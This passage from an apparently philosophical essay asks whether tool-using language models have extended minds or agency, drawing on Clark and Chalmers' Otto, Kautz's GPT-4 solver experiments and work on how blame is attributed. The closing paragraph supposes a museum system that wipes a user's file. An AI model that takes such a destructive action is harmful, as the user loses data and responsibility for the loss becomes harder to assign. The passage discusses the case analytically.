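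The tape in that example raises the question of whether a tool can be part of the thinker who uses it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind* that it can. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, Otto looks up its address in the notebook, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

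Clark and Chalmers set conditions on what counts as part of a mind, because otherwise every library would be part of its readers' minds. Otto meets them because he consults his notebook constantly, can easily get at the information in it and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information earlier, which is why it is in the notebook, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary. A calculator can be part of a person's thinking on similar terms, if it is reliably at hand when needed.

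The museum system's file is fairly similar to Otto's notebook. The model can open it with one call, and it wrote the entries itself after checking a source. Whether the file is always available depends on the developer. Models also tend to trust what tools return, even when they shouldn't, as the experiments with misleading search results showed. The search tool is less like the notebook, because the model has not already accepted the contents of a page it is reading for the first time.

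Meeting the conditions would not show that the model has a mind. Otto already has beliefs and desires without his notebook, and the argument only extends his mind to include it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard, the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Leonard would still be a thinker without his notes, but whether a language model is a thinker without its tools is disputed.

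Henry Kautz argues in *Tools Are All You Need* (in Nerode and Liu's *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, 2024) that a language model with reasoning tools is enough for true intelligence, since the model supplies quick, intuitive thinking and the tools supply slow, formal thinking. He gave GPT-4 a puzzle about three houses, their owners and their pets. When it worked alone, it listed the correct arrangement but then chose another that put the dog next to the cat, which the puzzle forbade. When it could use a program that solves logical formulas, it translated the clues into formulas correctly and got the right answer.

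On another problem, GPT-4 had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some facts. It entered the conclusion as an additional fact, so the solver could have shown only that the conclusion was consistent with the others, not that it followed from them. Kautz had to explain that it should enter the negation of the conclusion and check for a contradiction. The solver's reasoning was sound throughout, but the pair could reason only as well as GPT-4 translated the problems for the solver. Crediting the pair with formal reasoning also requires something like Clark and Chalmers' view. Someone who rejects that view can say that GPT-4 only used a tool that reasons.

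The extended mind thesis may also count against treating the model as an agent in its own right. Barandiaran and Almendros describe writers whose software continues their sentences as they type, and who accept the result as their own. If a user relies on the museum system every day and accepts its edits automatically, the system comes close to meeting Clark and Chalmers' conditions for being part of the user's mind. The person would then be the only agent, though oddly this description fits best when the person supervises the system least.

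### Disagreements about facts and about words

More experiments could settle some of these disputes, because the two sides expect different observations. Kenton and colleagues' test depends on whether a model changes its calls when it learns that their effects have changed, which can be observed. Experiments could also test Perrier and Bennett's claims about consistency and measure how much a model has memorised. The answers will differ between models and harnesses.

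All sides agree that the museum system has no metabolism and that its user chose the task, so disagreements about whether those facts rule out agency are largely about what "agency" means. The dispute between Searle and the functionalists is harder to classify. They could agree on every observation, but they disagree about more than the meaning of a word, because they have different theories of what understanding is.

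Calling a model an agent can still have practical effects. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that people attribute agency during social interaction, rather than finding it as a property inside an individual, and that their judgement can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They warn that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the developer to the model. If the museum system wipes the file, calling it an agent does not determine whether the user, the harness developer or the model developer should be held responsible for the loss.
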